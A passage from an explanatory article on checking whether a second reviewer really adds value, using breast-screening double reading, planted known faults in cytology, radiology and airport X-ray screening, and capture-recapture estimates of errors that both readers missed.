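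The service should count the second reader's false alarms too. In Coolen and colleagues' series, about one in seven of the women recalled only by the second reader had cancer. Among all the women whom the first reader had passed, about one in 400 had a cancer that the second reader found or that appeared before the next screen. If only about one in 400 of the women recalled by the second reader alone has cancer, that reader is doing no better than someone recalling women at random.

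### Why high agreement proves nothing

First readers in the English study passed 94.7% of women, so a second reader who passed everyone without opening the images would have agreed with them 94.7% of the time. The real second readers agreed about 96.6% of the time, less than two percentage points more. A second reader who copied every verdict would have agreed 100% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance agreement, would be 0 for the reader who passed everyone but a perfect 1 for the reader who copied.

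A useful test is to see how agreement changes when the first verdict is hidden. If the software can mask the verdict, the service can hide it for randomly chosen batches. Each second reader should read some batches with the verdict hidden and others with it visible. The service then compares how often second readers disagree with the first under each condition, separately for cases the first reader recalled and cases the first reader passed.

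The English figures give an idea of how many cases this takes. Second readers disagreed with 38.6% of the first reader's recalls when blinded and 33.0% when not. Suppose a service wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large, known as 80% power, using the usual 5% significance level. The number of recalls needed in each arm is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

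Here p₁ and p₂ are the two disagreement rates, 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. With rates of 0.386 and 0.330, each arm needs about 1,150 recalls. If first readers recall 5% of women, that takes about 23,000 screens per arm, or 46,000 in all. An average centre in the English double-reading cohort would need almost two years to screen that many women, but five centres could do it in under five months.

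Looking only at first-reader recalls saves a lot of work. Across all women, the disagreement rates were 3.57% and 3.37%, a difference that would take about 131,000 screens per arm to detect. Copied passes are the ones that cause missed cancers, but they are harder to detect than copied recalls. In England, blinded second readers flagged about 1.7% of the women whom the first reader had passed. If seeing the first verdict cut that to 1.5%, detecting the drop would take about 62,000 such women per arm.

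These numbers are minimums, because the formula treats every case as independent, although the same few readers judge many of them. A small test that finds no difference is weak evidence that none exists. With 200 recalls per arm, the margin of error is about nine percentage points, so the test could easily miss an effect as large as the English one.

### Planting known faults

A test of a second reader needs cases whose correct answers are already known, as cervical smear screening shows. Many American laboratories have someone rescreen smears that the first person called normal, then estimate their sensitivity from how many abnormal smears that person finds. According to Renshaw, Brimo and Auger (2009), in *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology*, most laboratories report a sensitivity well above 95%, while large blinded studies put the true figure at around 80%. The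 rescreen catches only about 30% of the misses.

Suppose 100 smears are abnormal and the first screener finds 80. The rescreen finds six of the other 20, so the laboratory knows of 86 abnormal smears and estimates its sensitivity at 80 out of 86, or 93%. This estimate rises as the rescreen misses more abnormal smears, and would reach 100% if the rescreen found none of the 20.

Planting smears already known to be abnormal lets a laboratory count how many the rescreener catches. When the Welsh screening programme began in 1999, all its laboratories gave a quick review to smears that had been called normal or inadequate. At least two of them mixed in known positive slides to test the review, as Castanon (2020) reports in *Technological advances*.

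In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without, under invented names, into the routine work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital over nine months. Radiologists learned that a case was planted only if they tried to file an abnormal report, and none reported having recognised one beforehand. They missed 15 of the 50 cancers, or 30%. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a single session, knowing it was a study, and missed 12% of the same cancers. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in routine work were found by all six.

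The likely reason is that cancer was rare in routine work (about 1% of cases, even with the planted ones) but present in half the cases in the test session. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings differed in other ways, but they think radiologists were unlikely to have tried harder in a test than when they believed a patient was waiting. Laboratory experiments that change only how common the targets are support this explanation. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes one in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained a target, 16% when 10% did and 30% when 1% did.

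*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to say they had found one, but on average they were no worse at telling targets from other things. The shift was larger when people learned after every case whether they had been right, perhaps because this kept reminding them how rare targets were. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the average shift may be exaggerated, and few studies used targets as rare as cancer is in screening.

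When faults are rare, both readers are also more likely to miss them. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cite earlier laboratory work in which a second searcher tended to miss the same rare targets as the first. Chen and Howe tried replacing the second searcher with extra images containing planted targets, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. The searchers, who were volunteers and not radiologists, found more targets but also raised more false alarms, and they showed no convincing improvement in telling images with a target from those without. Chen and Howe therefore did not recommend a clinical trial.

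A test session full of faults will thus make a second reader look better than they are. To measure everyday performance, a service should plant faults sparingly in ordinary work, but this makes the results imprecise. With 15 misses out of 50, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 19% to 44%. Each radiologist in the study saw only about eight planted cases, too few to judge anyone individually. The miss rate also depends on which faults the service plants. Some of the cancers that Evans and colleagues used came from mammograms that a radiologist had already passed.

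If second readers can normally see the first verdict, planted cases should include a first verdict too. A cancer case marked as normal by the first reader tests whether the second will contradict a colleague. The service must also keep planted cases out of its real results, as a bank would have to make sure that a planted payment was never sent.

Airports use planted faults far more routinely. Software inserts X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into images of passengers' bags, which gives security officers practice, feedback and a score. Under EU rules, officers at many airports who score below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening, as Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*.

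In a study at a European airport, officers caught 88% of the planted items on average. But when 51 officers examined a sample of the images, they judged 34% to be unrealistic. Some items seemed to pass through other objects, and others lay where no attacker would hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images of loose items in a tray but only 8% of images of bags. Officers who learn to spot fakes may score well without being equally good at finding real weapons, so a test should use faults taken from real cases wherever possible.

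### Following the cases that passed

Later outcomes show what happened to faults that nobody flagged. For example, breast screening services audit the earlier mammograms of women with interval cancers.

*AI for interpreting screening mammograms* describes one way to sort these earlier images. For 729 women who later had cancer, two experienced radiologists reviewed the mammograms that two readers had passed. They classed each cancer as missed, visible but not clear enough to act on, or invisible even in hindsight, and a third radiologist settled disagreements. Only the missed cancers are clearly errors by the original readers.

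Reviewers who know where the cancer appeared will see more on the earlier mammogram than the original readers could have been expected to see. Evans and colleagues note that estimates of the share missed range from 10% to 35%, depending partly on whether reviewers saw the later images first. The NHS rule that reviewers judge the earlier mammogram first reduces this bias, and mixing in normal mammograms would keep them from expecting a cancer every time.

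A service can also compare interval cancer rates under two arrangements, as the Dutch alternate-month study did, but this requires many more women than comparing agreement. A trial needs about 172,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 3.0 to 2.5 interval cancers per 1,000 women.

Other fields also have late outcomes, such as payments a bank has to reverse or bugs users report after a program's release. Like cancer records, these are incomplete because some faults are never found.

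### Estimating what both readers missed

A shortcut estimates how many errors both readers missed without any follow-up, but it relies on an assumption. Suppose one proofreader finds 40 errors in a text and another finds 30, and 24 of these are the same. The second found 24 of the first one's 40, or 60%. If the second also found 60% of all the errors, the text contains 30 / 0.6 = 50. Together, the proofreaders found 46, so four would remain.

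The mathematician George Pólya proposed this method for proofreaders in the 1970s. Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, sets out the reasoning. If there are N errors and the readers find them with probabilities p and q, they find about n₁ = pN and n₂ = qN. If they work independently, both find about pqN, and N cancels out neatly:

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / (number both found)

Ecologists call this capture-recapture because they estimate animal populations by marking the animals they catch and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch. For small counts, *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* uses an adjusted version that adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result, so it still gives an answer when the two sources have no cases in common.

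For the English mammograms, the formula gives 8,783 × 9,343 / 8,470, or about 9,688 cancers. The centres found 9,656, so the two readers apparently missed only about 32 in more than a million women.

Follow-up found some 2,070 interval cancers in women who had not been recalled. The true number may be higher, because Cooper and colleagues counted women without follow-up records as free of cancer. Many of these cancers were not visible on the screening mammogram, but ecancer cites estimates that 20% to 30% of interval cancers could have been spotted there, which would be about 410 to 620 cancers. The stricter NHS estimate is that 7% were visible enough for most readers to catch, which would be about 145. Arbitrators had decided not to recall some of these women after one reader flagged them, but that is unlikely to explain most of such a large gap.

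Capture-recapture depends on four assumptions. The population must not change between the two counts, and the analyst must be able to tell when both sources have found the same case. Two readers of the same mammograms nearly meet these two conditions. But the sources must also be independent, and every case must be equally likely to be found. Cancers do not meet the last condition.

The earlier example of plain and faint cancers shows how much this matters. Suppose there are now 1,200 cancers and two readers who don't influence each other. Each reader misses 10% of the plain cancers and 70% of the faint ones.

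| | Plain | Faint | All together |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cancers present | 900 | 300 | 1,200 |
| Found by each reader | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| Found by both | 729 | 27 | 756 |
| Actually missed by both | 9 | 147 | 156 |
| Missed by both, according to the formula | 9 | 147 | 27 |

The formula gives the exact number of misses for each kind of cancer separately, but when the two kinds are combined it estimates only 27 misses instead of 156. Most of the cancers that both readers found were plain, so the overlap makes the readers look better at finding faint cancers than they are. Sorting the cases by difficulty would solve the problem, but nobody knows how many faint cancers went unseen. A cancer that no reader can see is missing from all of the counts.

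Copying makes the estimate of missed cancers too low. If the second reader repeated every first verdict, both readers would find the same cancers, and the formula would give zero missed. Arbitration also lowers the English estimate. If arbitrators dismiss a cancer that only one reader flagged, that cancer is left out of the counts, and the two readers appear to overlap more than they did.

More data will not correct the estimate if the readers are not independent. Klazar's proof that the estimate becomes relatively more accurate as the number of errors grows applies only to independent readers, and the English estimate was far too low even with almost 10,000 cancers. Two readers' results alone cannot show whether the readers are independent. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* points out that checking whether two sources depend on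 each other requires at least a third source.

Software engineers have had the same difficulty estimating how many faults remain after several people inspect a program. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, report that the method underestimates the number, and propose correcting the estimates using experience from earlier inspections. The problem is likely to be at least as serious with AI reviewers. *PROBE* (2026) found that coding agents tend to find different bugs from the ones a project's maintainers fix, so two agents could agree closely and both miss the bugs that matter to the maintainers.

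When readers tend to miss the same faults, the estimate is best treated as a minimum. A high estimate is therefore worrying, and even a low one, like the 32 in England, doesn't justify skipping the follow-up.
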